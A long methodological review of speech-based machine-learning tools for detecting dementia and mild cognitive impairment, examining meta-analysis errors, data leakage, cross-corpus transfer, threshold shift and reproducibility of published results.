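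No one appears to have published a rerun of the 2022 regression on newer speech studies, and the three reviews behind it end in 2020. A small rerun is possible with a list of MCI studies in the review by Jafari and colleagues, which includes 21 accuracies from studies with 33 to 404 participants. Fitting the same kind of line to them gives a slope of +0.01 per unit of log sample size, with a 95% interval from about −0.05 to +0.07. Accuracy does not decline with sample size in these studies, but the interval includes the −0.04 that Berisha and colleagues found. Only one of the 21 studies had more than 180 participants, so they allow little comparison between small and large studies.

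### A meta-analysis that found no bias

In October 2025, Jafari and colleagues drew a more favourable conclusion from 54 studies. They pooled the studies that reported each measure and found 80% accuracy, 80% sensitivity and 77% specificity for separating people with MCI from controls, and an AUC of 0.78. Their tests detected neither publication bias nor heterogeneity (more variation between studies than chance would produce).

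Zero heterogeneity is hard to believe because the 21 accuracies range from 63% to 95% and the studies used different languages, tasks and models. The cause is how the review calculated standard errors. Its stated method uses the inverse of the two group sizes, and the formula √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) reproduces its published test statistic for accuracy. That formula suits a difference between two group averages, measured in standard deviations. Accuracy is a proportion, so its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the accuracy and n is the number of people tested.

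For a study with 25 patients, 25 controls and 80% accuracy, the review's formula gives a standard error of 28 percentage points. The 95% interval would run from 25% to 135%, which is impossible because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. The correct standard error is about 6 points. For all 21 studies combined (1,816 people), the review reports an interval of 70% to 89%, while the ordinary formula gives an interval of about 2 points either side of the average.

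Errors this large also hide real differences between studies. The usual test measures how far each study lies from the pooled average, divides that distance by the study's standard error, squares the result and adds up the squares. The total is called Q. If the studies differed only by chance, Q would be about one less than the number of studies, or 20 here. The heterogeneity score I² is the share of Q above that value:

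I² = (Q − 20) / Q, or zero if this is negative

With the review's standard errors, Q is about 2, so I² is zero. A Q that low should have raised suspicion, because it means the studies agree far more closely than chance would allow. Those standard errors are five times too large, which makes Q about 25 times too small. With ordinary standard errors, Q is about 60 and I² is 67%.

Jafari and colleagues had planned to switch to a random-effects model, which allows accuracy to differ between studies, if I² reached 50%. Such a model gives an estimated standard deviation of about 6 points between the studies' underlying accuracies, so another study of this kind could have an underlying accuracy anywhere from about 66% to 93%. The published interval is too narrow to predict the next study's underlying accuracy, although it is wider than it should be for the average.

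The pooled accuracy is also hard to interpret because the accuracy achievable by always guessing the larger group varies between studies. One of the 21 studies had 48 people with MCI and 356 controls, and its accuracy was 71%, whereas calling everyone healthy would have scored 88%.

### The missing studies and the bias test

The review left its two largest studies out of the pooled AUC to limit the effect of unequal sample sizes. One had 6,811 participants and an AUC of 0.61, and the other, from the Framingham Heart Study, had 797 and an AUC of 0.74. Together they had more than three times as many participants as all the other AUC studies combined. Adding them back with the review's own weights lowers the pooled AUC from 0.78 to about 0.71. Limiting one study's influence on an average can be reasonable, but a random-effects model would have done that without discarding the study.

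Egger's test for publication bias checks whether studies with larger standard errors report systematically better results. Overstating every standard error by the same factor does not change the test's result, so the error described above did not make it negative. The studies' similar sizes are a better explanation, especially without the two largest studies. *Magnetic resonance imaging for individual prediction of treatment response* (2021), a meta-analysis of brain scans in depression, advises against Egger's test for prediction studies because it often misses bias in them. That review used the recommended alternative, Deeks' test, and found that larger studies reported lower performance. Its search for unpublished work suggested no publication bias, so it remained unclear whether the cause was selective publishing or more varied patients in the larger studies.

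### What quality ratings miss

Jafari and colleagues rated 52 of the 54 studies they reviewed as high quality, although 25 of the 54 had fewer than 30 people per group. They used a general Joanna Briggs Institute checklist for analytical studies, which has no item on whether researchers kept test data separate from training data. They also counted cross-validation and feature selection as protections against overfitting, and five studies relied on feature selection alone, which can itself cause leakage.

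A second review used a checklist more specific to the subject and still gave generous ratings. Shankar, Bundele and Mukhopadhyay (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Natural Language Processing Techniques for Early Detection*, assessed 51 studies for their choice of participants, speech data and analysis. They rated the risk of bias in the analysis as low in 40 studies and high in only one. They rated the overall quality of 37 studies as "high" or "moderate to high".

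One of those 37 reported up to 99% accuracy for separating Alzheimer's patients from controls in the Pitt corpus. The review lists its sample size as 521, but only about 290 people in the corpus described the picture, so 521 must be the number of recordings. Because some people were recorded more than once, the same speakers may have been in both the training and test data, and the notes behind the rating do not mention this. They do mention limitations in how the study added altered copies of the data, which could also cause leakage. The review also rated the speech data as low risk because Pitt is an established database, although Liu and colleagues had shown that the silences in its original audio reveal the diagnosis.

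Shankar and colleagues did not calculate a pooled accuracy because the studies were too different. They conclude that combining sound and language works best, with an average accuracy of 87%. That average comes from 10 studies, compared with 6 for language alone and 2 for sound alone, and the studies used different people and tasks. They report the average for language alone as 83% in the abstract and 85.5% in the main text.

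A 2026 conference abstract, *Mild cognitive impairment detection using digital speech biomarkers*, handled the differences between studies better. Rodrigues dos Santos, Portela Macedo and colleagues pooled 34 studies with a hierarchical model, which estimates sensitivity and specificity together and lets both vary between studies. Sensitivity was 78% (95% interval 74–82%) and specificity 85% (81–89%), both close to the averages of Jafari and colleagues. But results varied substantially between studies, particularly for specificity, which had a variance of 1.13. If that figure is on the log-odds scale, as is usual for such models, specificity in individual studies would range from about 41% to 98%. A tool at the lower end would flag most of the healthy people it tested. The researchers assessed study quality with QUADAS-2, a checklist for studies of diagnostic tests, but the abstract does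 not report the ratings.

Risk-of-bias ratings can depend heavily on the checklist used. *Prediction of sentinel lymph node status in patients with early breast cancer* (2025), a review of imaging studies, rated the same 32 papers with two tools. It found 4 at high risk of bias with QUADAS-2 and 21 with PROBAST, which was made for prediction models. PROBAST has since been updated for machine learning. The stricter ratings by Young and colleagues suggest that the speech reviews might look much less reassuring if they used it.

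## Does a model trained on one set of recordings work on another?

Testing a model on people from somewhere else can expose several of these problems at once. A hum in one clinic's recordings or a lucky fit to 48 speakers will seldom help a model classify people recorded elsewhere. Strictly, such a test is external validation only if the people come from a source not used in development and the developers froze the whole system beforehand, including the preprocessing, the model and the decision threshold.

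A model can do worse on new recordings that were preprocessed differently from its training data. Sun and colleagues cleaned the original Pitt recordings with each of five noise-removal tools and trained a model on each version. They tested the models on the Lu corpus, a small, separate collection of English Cookie Theft recordings. All five models did better when the same tool had cleaned the test recordings too. The organisers of ADReSS and ADReSSo did not publish their exact cleaning procedures, so a team that trains on those benchmarks cannot clean a new clinic's recordings in exactly the same way.

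### Weaker and stronger tests

Many published tests meet only part of the definition. This table is ordered roughly from the weakest test to the strongest, but a new microphone can reduce accuracy more than a new hospital can, and many real tests change several things at once.

| Where the test speakers come from | What changes besides the speakers |
|---|---|
| A random share of the same dataset | Nothing |
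| The same clinic, at a later date | Staff, equipment and diagnostic habits, if they have drifted |
| Another site | Recruitment, rooms, interviewers, diagnostic practice |
| Another recording device | Sound quality, file format, transcription errors |
| Another speaking task | Vocabulary, length, amount of pausing |
| Another language | Vocabulary, grammar, speech recogniser, and usually the site |

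*Motor, Cognitive, or Corpus?* (2026) tested models that detect Parkinson's disease from speech on new recordings. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, fell by 1.9 points on a repeat recording, 12.5 points under new recording conditions and 16.3 points on another corpus. The transferred models still distinguished Parkinson's patients from healthy people moderately well, but could not distinguish Parkinson's patients from people with dementia. They had apparently learned to detect unhealthy speech in general. The cohorts were small, so the exact sizes of the drops are uncertain.

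A test between two datasets with different names can look stronger than it is, because the datasets may share recordings. *Foundation Model-based Evaluation of Neuropsychiatric Disorders* (2025) reports strong transfer between English datasets, with F1 scores mostly above 70% to 80%, and poor transfer between languages. The English datasets include both Pitt and ADReSS, which is a selection from Pitt. A model trained on one and tested on the other may therefore be tested on recordings used in its training, which makes the test weaker than an ordinary random split by speaker. The same problem affects any pairing of Pitt, ADReSS, ADReSSo and the English part of ADReSS-M.

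### Holding out one corpus at a time

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Alzheimer's Speech Screening Fails to Generalize*, used a more demanding design. (Their paper is unrelated to the Lu corpus.) They gathered four corpora with 1,561 recordings of 663 speakers, then trained on three and tested on the fourth, repeating this until each corpus had been the test set. They scaled the data, selected features and set thresholds using only the three training corpora.

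Their main model turned each transcript into an embedding with XLM-R, a text network pretrained on many languages, and fitted a simple classifier to the embeddings. A second model did the same with sound, using wav2vec 2.0. These are the AUCs per speaker, with the TAUKADIAL figure for text worked out from the published average:

| Held-out corpus | Speakers | Language, as listed | AUC from text | AUC from sound |
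|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCMMSC | 116 | Mandarin | 0.520 | 0.462 |
| Pitt | 291 | English | 0.739 | 0.502 |
| TAUKADIAL | 169 | Mandarin | 0.85 | 0.835 |
| Chou | 87 | Mandarin | 0.968 | 0.955 |
| Average | | | 0.769 | 0.688 |

The average of 0.769 combines results that range from near-perfect to near-chance. Lu and colleagues argue that developers should report the result on the worst corpus as well as the average, because the average may not match how a model performs in a particular clinic.

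The two highest rows are probably too good, because the Chou and TAUKADIAL corpora seem to share recordings. The paper describes its TAUKADIAL data as a Mandarin subset, but its 507 recordings match the size of the whole TAUKADIAL benchmark, including the English half. The Chinese half has 261 recordings, three per person, so it covers 87 people. The Chou corpus also has 261 recordings from 87 people. Both come from Cardinal Tien Hospital in Taipei, and TalkBank lists the TAUKADIAL paper among the references for Chou. The picture tasks are also similar. DementiaBank's *Mandarin Chou Corpus* page describes scenes of a father at home, a night market and a park in Taiwan, and the TAUKADIAL speakers described three pictures of Taiwanese culture.

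If these are the same recordings, every speaker in the held-out Chou corpus and about half of the held-out TAUKADIAL set were also in the training data, and the total would be about 576 different people. The sound model's results fit that explanation, because it was no better than guessing on NCMMSC and Pitt but excellent on the two corpora that seem to overlap. The text model's average AUC on Pitt and NCMMSC, the two test sets without this apparent overlap, is 0.63.

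### Markers that held and markers that reversed

Lu and colleagues also computed 70 interpretable markers, such as the share of pronouns or the length of pauses, and compared impaired and healthy speakers within each corpus. Fifty-nine of the markers were higher in the impaired group in at least one corpus and lower in at least one other. In all four corpora, impaired speakers used more pronouns and more function words (words such as "the" and "of"), and had a lower ratio of content words to function words and a lower timestamp coverage ratio.

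Timing markers were much less stable. The share of silence was higher among impaired speakers in three corpora but lower in NCMMSC, which mixes picture descriptions, fluency tests and free conversation. Speech rate was higher among impaired speakers in NCMMSC and Pitt and lower in the other two. The measured length of a pause depends on how quiet the audio must be for the software to count it as silence, on the microphone and on where someone cut the recording. Pronoun counts don't depend on recording conditions if the transcript is correct. People also pause for different reasons when they list animals than when they chat.

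Chance alone could produce a count close to 59, because Lu and colleagues counted any change of sign, however small the difference. If a marker had no link to impairment, its direction in each corpus would be random. It would point the same way in all four corpora one time in eight, so about 61 of 70 such markers would appear to reverse. If Chou and TAUKADIAL largely repeat each other, there are closer to three independent corpora, and about 52 would reverse. The observed 59 lies between these figures. Most of the markers may therefore carry little information, rather than strong information that changes direction between corpora.

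By the same reasoning, agreement across four corpora is weak evidence that a marker is real, because roughly 9 to 18 of 70 useless markers would also agree by chance. The pronoun ratio has better support. In each round, Lu and colleagues picked the four markers that best separated the groups in the training corpora, and the pronoun ratio was the only one they picked every time. It also fits the empty speech that clinicians describe in early Alzheimer's disease.

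The four chosen markers alone gave an average AUC of 0.629 and a worst case of 0.588. Using all 70 markers gave 0.538 and 0.395, so adding more of them made matters worse. Lu and colleagues then combined the two approaches:

combined score = α × marker score + (1 − α) × text score

With α = 0.5, the average AUC was 0.785. With α = 0.75, the average was lower, but the worst-case AUC, on NCMMSC, was 0.615, compared with 0.520 for the text model. No single setting achieved both 0.785 and 0.615. The 95% interval for the gain of 0.095 on NCMMSC runs from −0.004 to 0.195, so the true gain could be zero, and an AUC of 0.615 is still too low for screening.

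### What the controls could detect

Lu and colleagues ran several control experiments. Models trained on randomly shuffled diagnoses had an average AUC of 0.490, which suggests that the test labels did not leak through the procedure. Models given only details such as age and sex scored 0.469. Models given only the length of the transcript or recording scored 0.580 (interval 0.458 to 0.694), not far below the 0.629 for the four selected markers.

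A model given only each speaker's corpus scored 0.500, the only possible result, because everyone in the held-out corpus gets the same value and cannot be ranked. A separate classifier that predicted the corpus from the markers reached 0.899, so the corpora differ a great deal, as expected given their different languages and tasks. None of these controls would have revealed the shared speakers, and they did not include a silence-only baseline.

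The study also covers only two languages, and three of its four corpora are labelled Mandarin. It merges Alzheimer's disease, MCI and other impairments into one category of "cognitive risk", although the Pitt patients mostly had established dementia and the TAUKADIAL patients had MCI. A drop in performance between corpora may therefore reflect milder patients as well as a different language or recording room.

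### From English to Greek

The ADReSS-M competition, described in *Multilingual Alzheimer's Dementia Recognition through Spontaneous Speech* (Luz, Haider and colleagues, 2023), tested transfer between languages. Teams received 237 English Cookie Theft recordings for training and were asked to classify Greek speakers describing a photograph of a lion and its cub. The training and test recordings differed in language, picture, site and file format at once. Teams also received eight Greek recordings for development and could submit up to five sets of answers.

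*An overview of the ADReSS-M Signal Processing Grand Challenge*, by Luz, Haider and colleagues, reports results for the 46 Greek test speakers, of whom 22 had Alzheimer's disease or MCI. The organisers' baseline classified 34 correctly (73.9%), with a sensitivity of 68.2% and a specificity of 79.2%, and 20 of the 24 teams did no better. The winners classified 40 correctly (87.0%) and the runners-up reached 82.6%, both well ahead of the other teams. The winning score has a 95% interval of about 74% to 94%, and it is probably partly due to luck because it was the best of up to 120 attempts.

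Age may explain part of these results. The organisers had matched the English speakers for age and sex but not the Greek ones, and the Greek patients were on average almost seven years older than the controls. Given the published standard deviations, age alone would give an AUC of about 0.74 on the Greek test, and a simple age cut-off would classify about two-thirds of the speakers correctly. Both the baseline and the second-placed system, described in *Cross-Lingual Transfer Learning for Alzheimer's Detection From Spontaneous Speech* (2023), used age and sex as inputs. The second-placed system was also trained on a mix of Greek and English recordings, so it had already been adapted to Greek.

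The change of picture hurt methods that rely on words. One team converted the Greek speech into English text and applied a language model, which scored an F1 of 0.55, compared with 0.72 for features of the sound. A model that has learned what people usually mention about a stolen cookie can use little of that when they describe a lion. *An Automatic and Speech‐based Cross‐Lingual Classification Framework* (Wu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) kept the Cookie Theft task and changed only the language and the cohort. It reported 74% accuracy and an AUC of 0.75 when moving from ADReSSo to Chinese speakers.

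### Mild impairment in English and Chinese

TAUKADIAL, a 2024 competition, is a weaker test of transfer but sets a harder diagnostic task. *Connected Speech-Based Cognitive Assessment in Chinese and English* (Luz, De La Fuente Garcia and colleagues, 2024) reports that 169 people each described three pictures. The English speakers had answered advertisements aimed at people with memory concerns and took part by video call, while the Chinese speakers were recruited through the study in Taipei. The training and test sets contain different people from the same two sources, so TAUKADIAL does not test a model on an unfamiliar language or site. In the training set, people with MCI averaged 25.8 on the MMSE and controls 29.1, a much smaller gap than in ADReSS.

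The baseline reached a balanced accuracy of 59.2%, where guessing gives 50%. Even that overstates its performance, because Luz and colleagues tried seven combinations of features and reported the one with the best test score, which had been the worst of the seven in cross-validation (50.9%). The seven averaged 61% in cross-validation and 53% on the test set. The model scored about 60% in each of the two languages. Luz and colleagues took this as a sign that it generalises, but they had trained it on both languages. The published figures also conflict, because sensitivities of 80% in English and 81% in Chinese cannot combine to give the overall figure of 59.7%.

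Later systems had the same gap. *Unveil Multi-Picture Descriptions for Multilingual Mild Cognitive Impairment Detection via Contrastive Learning* (2025) notes that several systems before it scored higher in cross-validation but stayed below 60% on the test set. *Segment-Level Mandarin Chinese Speech-Based Cognitive Impairment Detection via an Autoencoder* (2026) merged the Mandarin training and test sets and ran ten-fold cross-validation on the combined data. This let the study use the same procedure for each of its Mandarin datasets, but it removed the fixed test set on which other systems had done badly.

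### An unchanged model in three places

Lima and colleagues came closer to strict external validation. They trained a random forest, a classifier that averages many decision trees, on 100 language features from automatic transcripts of 166 ADReSSo speakers. They tested it without retraining on the ADReSSo test set, on 54 recordings from the Lu corpus, and on 22 residents of retirement homes who described the same picture in English or Spanish. Software translated the Spanish transcripts into English.

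| Test data | People tested, as reported | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADReSSo test set | 71 | 0.857 | 69.4% | 83.3% |
| Lu corpus | 54 | 0.846 | 80.0% | 74.1% |
| Retirement homes | 22 | 0.654 | 70.0% | 52.5% |

The Lu result is some of the better evidence that a speech model can transfer, although the conditions were favourable, with the same picture, the same language and people with diagnosed dementia. The retirement-home result is worse but very uncertain. Only eight of the residents counted as healthy, so a specificity of 52.5% means the model wrongly flagged about four of them. If the 95% interval for the AUC allowed for the choice of residents, it would run from about 0.4 to 0.9 instead of the published 0.55 to 0.70.

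The two groups were also labelled differently. The residents had no dementia diagnoses, and Lima and colleagues counted those who scored below 26 on the MMSE as impaired. Most of the impaired residents had mild problems, which is closer to what a screening tool would be used to detect.

A second model predicted the residents' MMSE scores no more accurately than giving every resident the group's average score would have. Its root mean square error was 4.2 points, while the residents' true scores had a standard deviation of 3.9. Its average error, 3.3 points among the residents and 3.7 on the ADReSSo test set, looked small among the residents because their scores lay close together.

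### Why the ranking can survive when the threshold fails

If a new microphone or a weaker speech recogniser raises everyone's score by the same amount, people's ranking doesn't change, so the AUC stays the same, but more people score above the threshold.

Suppose healthy people's scores average 0 and patients' scores average 1.5, each with a standard deviation of 1. The AUC is Φ(1.5 / √2) ≈ 0.86, and a threshold of 0.75 gives a sensitivity and a specificity of 77%. At a new clinic, everyone scores 0.7 higher. The AUC is still 0.86, but the same threshold now gives a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 52%, so the tool flags nearly half of the healthy people.

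The Lu corpus results above show a milder version of this pattern. AUC barely changed, sensitivity rose and specificity fell, although the fall in specificity amounts to only two or three people. *Validating objective and scalable speech markers of depression* reports a larger drop for a speech model, whose AUC fell from 0.93 in an earlier single-site study to 0.63 among 39 people at a new site. At the new site, sensitivity was 95% and specificity 32%, so the model flagged most people whether or not they had depression.

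In *Towards a speech-based digital biomarker for cognitive impairment*, Heitz, Engler and Langer (2026) trained models on recordings of 1,003 older adults in Britain and the United States to predict scores on cognitive tests, then applied them to the ADReSS recordings. The models still tended to rank patients below controls. Patients' predicted scores were lower on average by 0.51 to 0.90 standard deviations, depending on the ability, which corresponds to AUCs of about 0.64 to 0.74. These comparisons do not provide a cut-off that a clinic could use.

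The stated risk can fail even when the scores do not shift. A model is well calibrated if, among people to whom it assigns a 65% risk, about 65% have the condition. That depends on how common the condition is. If only prevalence changes, the correction is simple:

new odds = old odds × (odds of the condition in the new population / odds in the training data)

Lima and colleagues sorted people into Green, Amber and Red bands, with Red starting at a 65% risk. Their training data had 87 patients and 79 controls. In a population where 10% have the condition, a person at the Red boundary would have a risk of about 16%, even if the model distinguished patients from controls just as well.

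The model also worked less well in the retirement homes than on the ADReSSo test set. With the Amber group left out, as in Lima and colleagues' analysis, specificity fell from 96.7% to 73.5% and sensitivity from 67.6% to 53.0%. With equal numbers of impaired and healthy people, a Red result would be right about 95% of the time on the ADReSSo test set and 67% in the retirement homes.

Huang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Clinical Generalizability of Machine Learning-Based Alzheimer's Disease Detection*, distinguish three kinds of shift. Covariate shift changes the inputs, for example through a new microphone. Label shift changes how common each condition is. Concept shift changes the relationship between the inputs and the diagnosis, as when silence is more common among patients than controls in one corpus but less common in another. A new threshold can often correct for a uniform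 rise in scores, and the odds formula corrects for a change in prevalence. Neither corrects for concept shift, because the order of the scores is wrong. On NCMMSC, where the text model had an AUC of 0.520, hardly any threshold would have done better than chance.

### Retraining on local data

A clinic that collects its own recordings can use them to adjust the system. It can move the threshold, which requires estimating one number, or rescale the predicted risks, which usually requires estimating two. It can also retrain the classifier, which may repair concept shift but needs recordings from far more people. Huang and colleagues distinguish adjustment with local data, called domain adaptation, from domain generalisation, which aims to build a model that works in new places without local data.

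Even moving a threshold takes more data than one might expect. Suppose a clinic records 30 healthy people and sets the threshold so that 27 pass, a specificity of 90%. The true specificity among its future patients could be anywhere from about 74% to 96%. Estimating sensitivity requires a similar number of people with confirmed impairment, and they must resemble the people the clinic will screen.

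Retraining also brings back the risks of developing a model, such as learning from confounds and recording cues. Once a person's recordings have guided the adjustment, that person's results are no longer a fair test. Scores can mislead even when only eight recordings are used this way. One ADReSS-M team classified seven of the eight Greek samples correctly (87.5%) but reached 73.9% on the Greek test set.

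Earlier external test results do not apply to a model that a clinic has since adapted. The clinic needs to freeze the adapted version and test it on local people whose recordings it did not use for the adaptation. A good result would support using the tool at that clinic, but another hospital would need its own test.

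## Can other researchers reproduce a published result?

When a model does badly at a new hospital, the people or equipment there may differ, or the original result may have been wrong. Telling these apart requires checking the original result, which researchers can do in three ways. A rerun uses the same data and code and should give the same number. In a rebuild, another team uses the same data but writes the system from the paper's description. A replication looks for the same effect in a new sample. *A software pipeline for systematizing machine learning of speech data* (2025) calls a successful rerun "reproducibility" and a successful replication "replicability", but neither term quite covers a rebuild.

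Rerunning the published code can confirm that it produces the published number, but not that the number is a fair estimate of accuracy. If a script selects features on the whole dataset before splitting it, it will produce the same inflated accuracy every time. A second team that writes its own code for the method can expose the mistake if it splits the data before selecting features.

### Missing code, data and settings

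Many papers cannot be rerun. According to a count cited in the 2025 pipeline paper, only 40% of the papers examined from Interspeech, a large speech technology conference, came with code and data. *NarraSpace* (2026), which describes a dementia classifier for picture descriptions, states more clearly than most papers what is missing. It specifies the features, the evaluation procedure and the exact software versions, but its public files contain only the manuscript and figures. Anyone rerunning it would need the same versions of the models, the code that aligns transcripts with sound, the fitted classifiers, and permission to use the recordings. They would also have to reconstruct the language model prompts, because the system chose the examples in them partly at random.

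Even with the code, a second team needs to know which recordings the first one used. Of the 51 studies that de la Fuente Garcia and colleagues reviewed, 39 did not report whether their data were available. Nine others named DementiaBank as their source, but only two specified exactly which subset of the Pitt corpus they used.

The subset matters because teams select from the Pitt corpus differently, as the W3PHIAI organisers pointed out. Sun and colleagues count 552 Cookie Theft recordings, while *Multilingual Detection of Alzheimer's Disease from Speech* (2026) has 549. *Speech Paralinguistic Approach for Detecting Dementia Using Gated Convolutional Neural Network* (2020) used 488, from 267 people. Niemelä and colleagues distinguish a commonly used subset of 101 controls and 181 patients from an extended version with 104 controls and 208 patients, which includes later changes to some diagnoses.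 *Predicting Early Indicators of Cognitive Decline from Verbal Utterances* (2020) treated 43 transcripts from people with MCI as a separate group, although other studies count such people as patients.

These choices affect how to interpret a reported accuracy. A model that labelled everyone a patient would be right for 52% of the 488 recordings, but for 67% of the people in the extended version. An accuracy of 80% is therefore 28 points above that baseline in the first case and 13 points above it in the second.

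Random choices add further variation. Training a neural network usually starts from random numbers, and software often assigns speakers to folds at random. Publishing the seed, the number that determines these choices, helps others repeat them. Sun and colleagues published their code and ran every experiment with five seeds, which also shows how much the result depends on chance.

The exact speech recogniser or language model used in a study is harder to identify and preserve. A paper that names only a family of models forces a second team to guess the size and version. If the model runs on a company's servers, the company can change or withdraw it, and then nobody can repeat the experiment exactly. Saving the transcripts and the model's answers would let others check the later steps, if the data rules allow sharing them.

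### How datasets are shared

DementiaBank gives its files only to approved members, who use a password and may not repost protected data. This protects the people whose voices and diagnoses are in the archive, but still lets many teams work on the same recordings. Researchers can publish their code and a list of file names so that other members can assemble the same dataset. For most studies of the Pitt corpus, that list would take little effort to publish and would remove much of the uncertainty about which recordings were used.

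Many clinical cohorts are more restricted. Sun and colleagues note that they could not use some larger English collections of Alzheimer's speech because those collections are not public. Other teams offer data "upon reasonable request", so access depends on the team's judgement and on someone still being there to answer. Outsiders may be able to read the full method but have no way to check the reported result.

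Newer collections make results easier to compare. *PROCESS-2* (2026) has recordings of 400 people doing three speaking tasks, with manual transcripts and predefined splits for evaluation. *The PARLO Dementia Corpus* (Braun, Witzl and colleagues, 2026) describes 208 German speakers recorded at nine memory clinics on the same model of iPad. It recommends keeping speakers separate in cross-validation and also holding out one clinic at a time, which is possible because the data include each person's clinic. The corpus has picture descriptions from 195 people and complete sets of tasks from 171, so papers will still need to state which subset they used.

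### A shared pipeline and three earlier studies

Code written for one project is often hard to run elsewhere because it depends on particular folders and software libraries. *TRESTLE* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) proposed a shared toolkit for preparing speech and text data, partly to make different teams' results easier to compare. The 2025 pipeline paper extends this idea to training and testing. Its software reads a configuration file that lists the steps in order and their settings, such as the strength of noise removal, the feature set and the number of folds. Another team can run the same file on its own copy of the data. For every fold, the software saves the predictions, the chosen settings and the trained model. It also keeps all of a person's recordings in the same fold.

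The developers tested the pipeline on three datasets from earlier work. They used four sets of acoustic features and two types of classifier, and these are the best results:

| Dataset | Task | Measure | New result | Earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAUKADIAL, 129 speakers | MCI or control | Balanced accuracy | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| TAUKADIAL, 129 speakers | Predict MMSE | Error in points | 2.73 | 2.86 |
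| AVEC 2013, German speech | Predict depression score | Error in points | 11.00 | 11.90 and 9.75 |
| Spanish pilot, 12 speakers | Aphasia or control | F1 | 0.43 | None comparable |

The match on the MCI task is weaker evidence than it looks. The eight combinations of features and classifiers scored from 0.47 to 0.66, and the best one's 95% interval ran from 0.60 to 0.73, so quite different systems could have matched the baseline. These scores also come from cross-validation on the training speakers. The competition organisers' models scored lower on the test set than in cross-validation, so a cross-validation score can be too high even if it is reproducible.

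The improvement in predicting MMSE scores may depend on how the error was averaged. The pipeline calculated the error in each of 20 folds and took the mean, 2.73 points, with a standard deviation of 1.18. Averaging the squared errors across all speakers and then taking the square root would give about 2.96. If the organisers calculated their baseline error of 2.86 that way, the new model was slightly worse than the baseline.

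The depression result shows how much tuning can matter. Two of the pipeline's developers had reported the error of 9.75 points in a 2019 study, but the new model did not match it. They expected the gap because they had not tried to improve the new model further. Predicting the average depression score for everyone would produce an error of about 12.3 points, so the new model achieved less than two-thirds of the earlier study's improvement over that baseline.

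Published attempts to rebuild one of the high-scoring dementia classifiers are hard to find, and the pipeline paper compared its results only with a modest baseline. The closest to a direct check is Gauder and colleagues' re-examination of their own 2021 system, whose accuracy they now partly attribute to recording conditions.

### The ADReSSo transcription benchmark

Samanta (2026), in *Impact of automatic speech recognition quality on Alzheimer's disease detection*, measured how much the choice of speech recogniser affects the result. The study transcribed the 166 ADReSSo training recordings with two sizes of OpenAI's recogniser Whisper, "base" and the larger "small", and kept every later step the same. The system removed common English words, counted the remaining words and two-word phrases, and gave more weight to those that appeared in fewer transcripts. Two simple classifiers then separated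 patients from controls.

Samanta ran five-fold cross-validation five times with different random splits, which gave 25 scores for each system. A paired t-test compared the two recognisers fold by fold:

| Classifier | Balanced accuracy, base | Balanced accuracy, small | Published p | p allowing for overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 74.9% | 77.6% | 0.022 | 0.37 |
| Linear support vector machine | 73.5% | 78.5% | 0.0007 | 0.16 |

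The last column is a recalculation. An ordinary t-test treats the 25 differences as independent, but every speaker is tested five times and the training sets share most of their speakers. With average difference d and standard deviation s, the published test is:

t = d / (s × √(1/25))

A common correction adds the ratio of test speakers to training speakers, which is 1/4 in five-fold cross-validation:

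t = d / (s × √(1/25 + 1/4))

This makes each t value about 63% smaller, and neither difference remains significant. The larger recogniser may well be better, but 166 recordings are too few to establish that this way. The study also used recogniser size as a stand-in for transcript quality, since ADReSSo has no manual transcripts. Still, a gap of three to five points is a good reason for papers to state exactly which recogniser they used.

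The model associated Alzheimer's disease with terms including "tell", "going", "happening", "picture" and the phrase "tell going". Samanta interprets such words as signs of vague speech, but they also resemble an interviewer's prompt, such as "tell me what's going on in the picture", with the common words removed. If the recogniser transcribed both speakers, the model's predictions may partly reflect how often the interviewer had to prompt.

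Samanta calls the study a reproducible benchmark and describes it in enough detail for other researchers to rebuild it. They could not yet rerun the original code, because the scripts were only "intended for release". Checking some results also requires the original predictions. For logistic regression with the larger speech recogniser, the published confusion matrix implies a balanced accuracy of 76.6%, a percentage point below the figure in the table. Samanta drew the ROC curve, which should show sensitivity at each specificity, from the AUC of 0.853 instead of from stored scores. Many different curves have the same AUC, so readers cannot use this one to choose a threshold.

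Samanta also produced predictions for the 71 official test speakers but could not score them, because the release did not include the speakers' diagnoses. Lima and colleagues did report results on those speakers. Unless every team can submit predictions to the organisers for scoring, some papers will report test results and others cross-validation results on the same benchmark, and readers cannot compare the two directly.

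### The same person on another day

Rerunning an analysis on the same recordings cannot show whether the speech features are stable over time. A person may speak differently a week later, which changes the features even if their cognition has not changed. Researchers measure this stability with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), roughly the share of the variation in a measurement that comes from lasting differences between people. An ICC of 1 means that repeated recordings agree perfectly, and many researchers regard 0.75 as good.

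van den Berg, de Boer and colleagues (2024), in *Digital remote assessment of speech acoustics in cognitively unimpaired adults*, recorded 50 cognitively healthy Dutch speakers, aged 68 on average, at home on a tablet. The participants described pictures and answered open questions on five days, then repeated everything two to three weeks later. The table shows the smallest number of recordings that had to be averaged for each feature to reach an ICC of 0.75, using whichever task worked best.

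| Recordings averaged | Features |
|---|---|
| 1 | Average pitch |
| 2 | Loudness, two measures of irregularity in the voice, pauses of one to two seconds, number of pauses relative to stretches of speech |
| 3 | Variation in loudness, share of time spent speaking |
| 5 | Pauses longer than two seconds, average pause length, total length |

Pitch is probably the most repeatable feature because it differs so much between men and women. It is useful for recognising a speaker but is little help in detecting dementia. Pauses are more relevant to dementia but less repeatable. The ICCs would probably be higher in a more varied group that included patients, as the correlations were in the Syndrom-Kurz-Test study.

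Robin, van den Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the stability of dementia‐relevant speech measures*, analysed what appear to be the same 50 people, so their study is not an independent replication. Across the five days, the ICCs of ten selected measures ranged from 0.22 to 0.92, and seven were above 0.5 both when the picture stayed the same and when it changed. *Lexical Speech Features of Spontaneous Speech in Older Persons* compared 16 vocabulary features across three picture descriptions. The average correlation between descriptions was 0.64 in cognitively healthy people and 0.66 in people with MCI. Speaking speed can be steadier. In *Digital Remote Assessment of Motor and Speech Changes in Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis*, healthy people's syllable rate had an ICC of 0.86.

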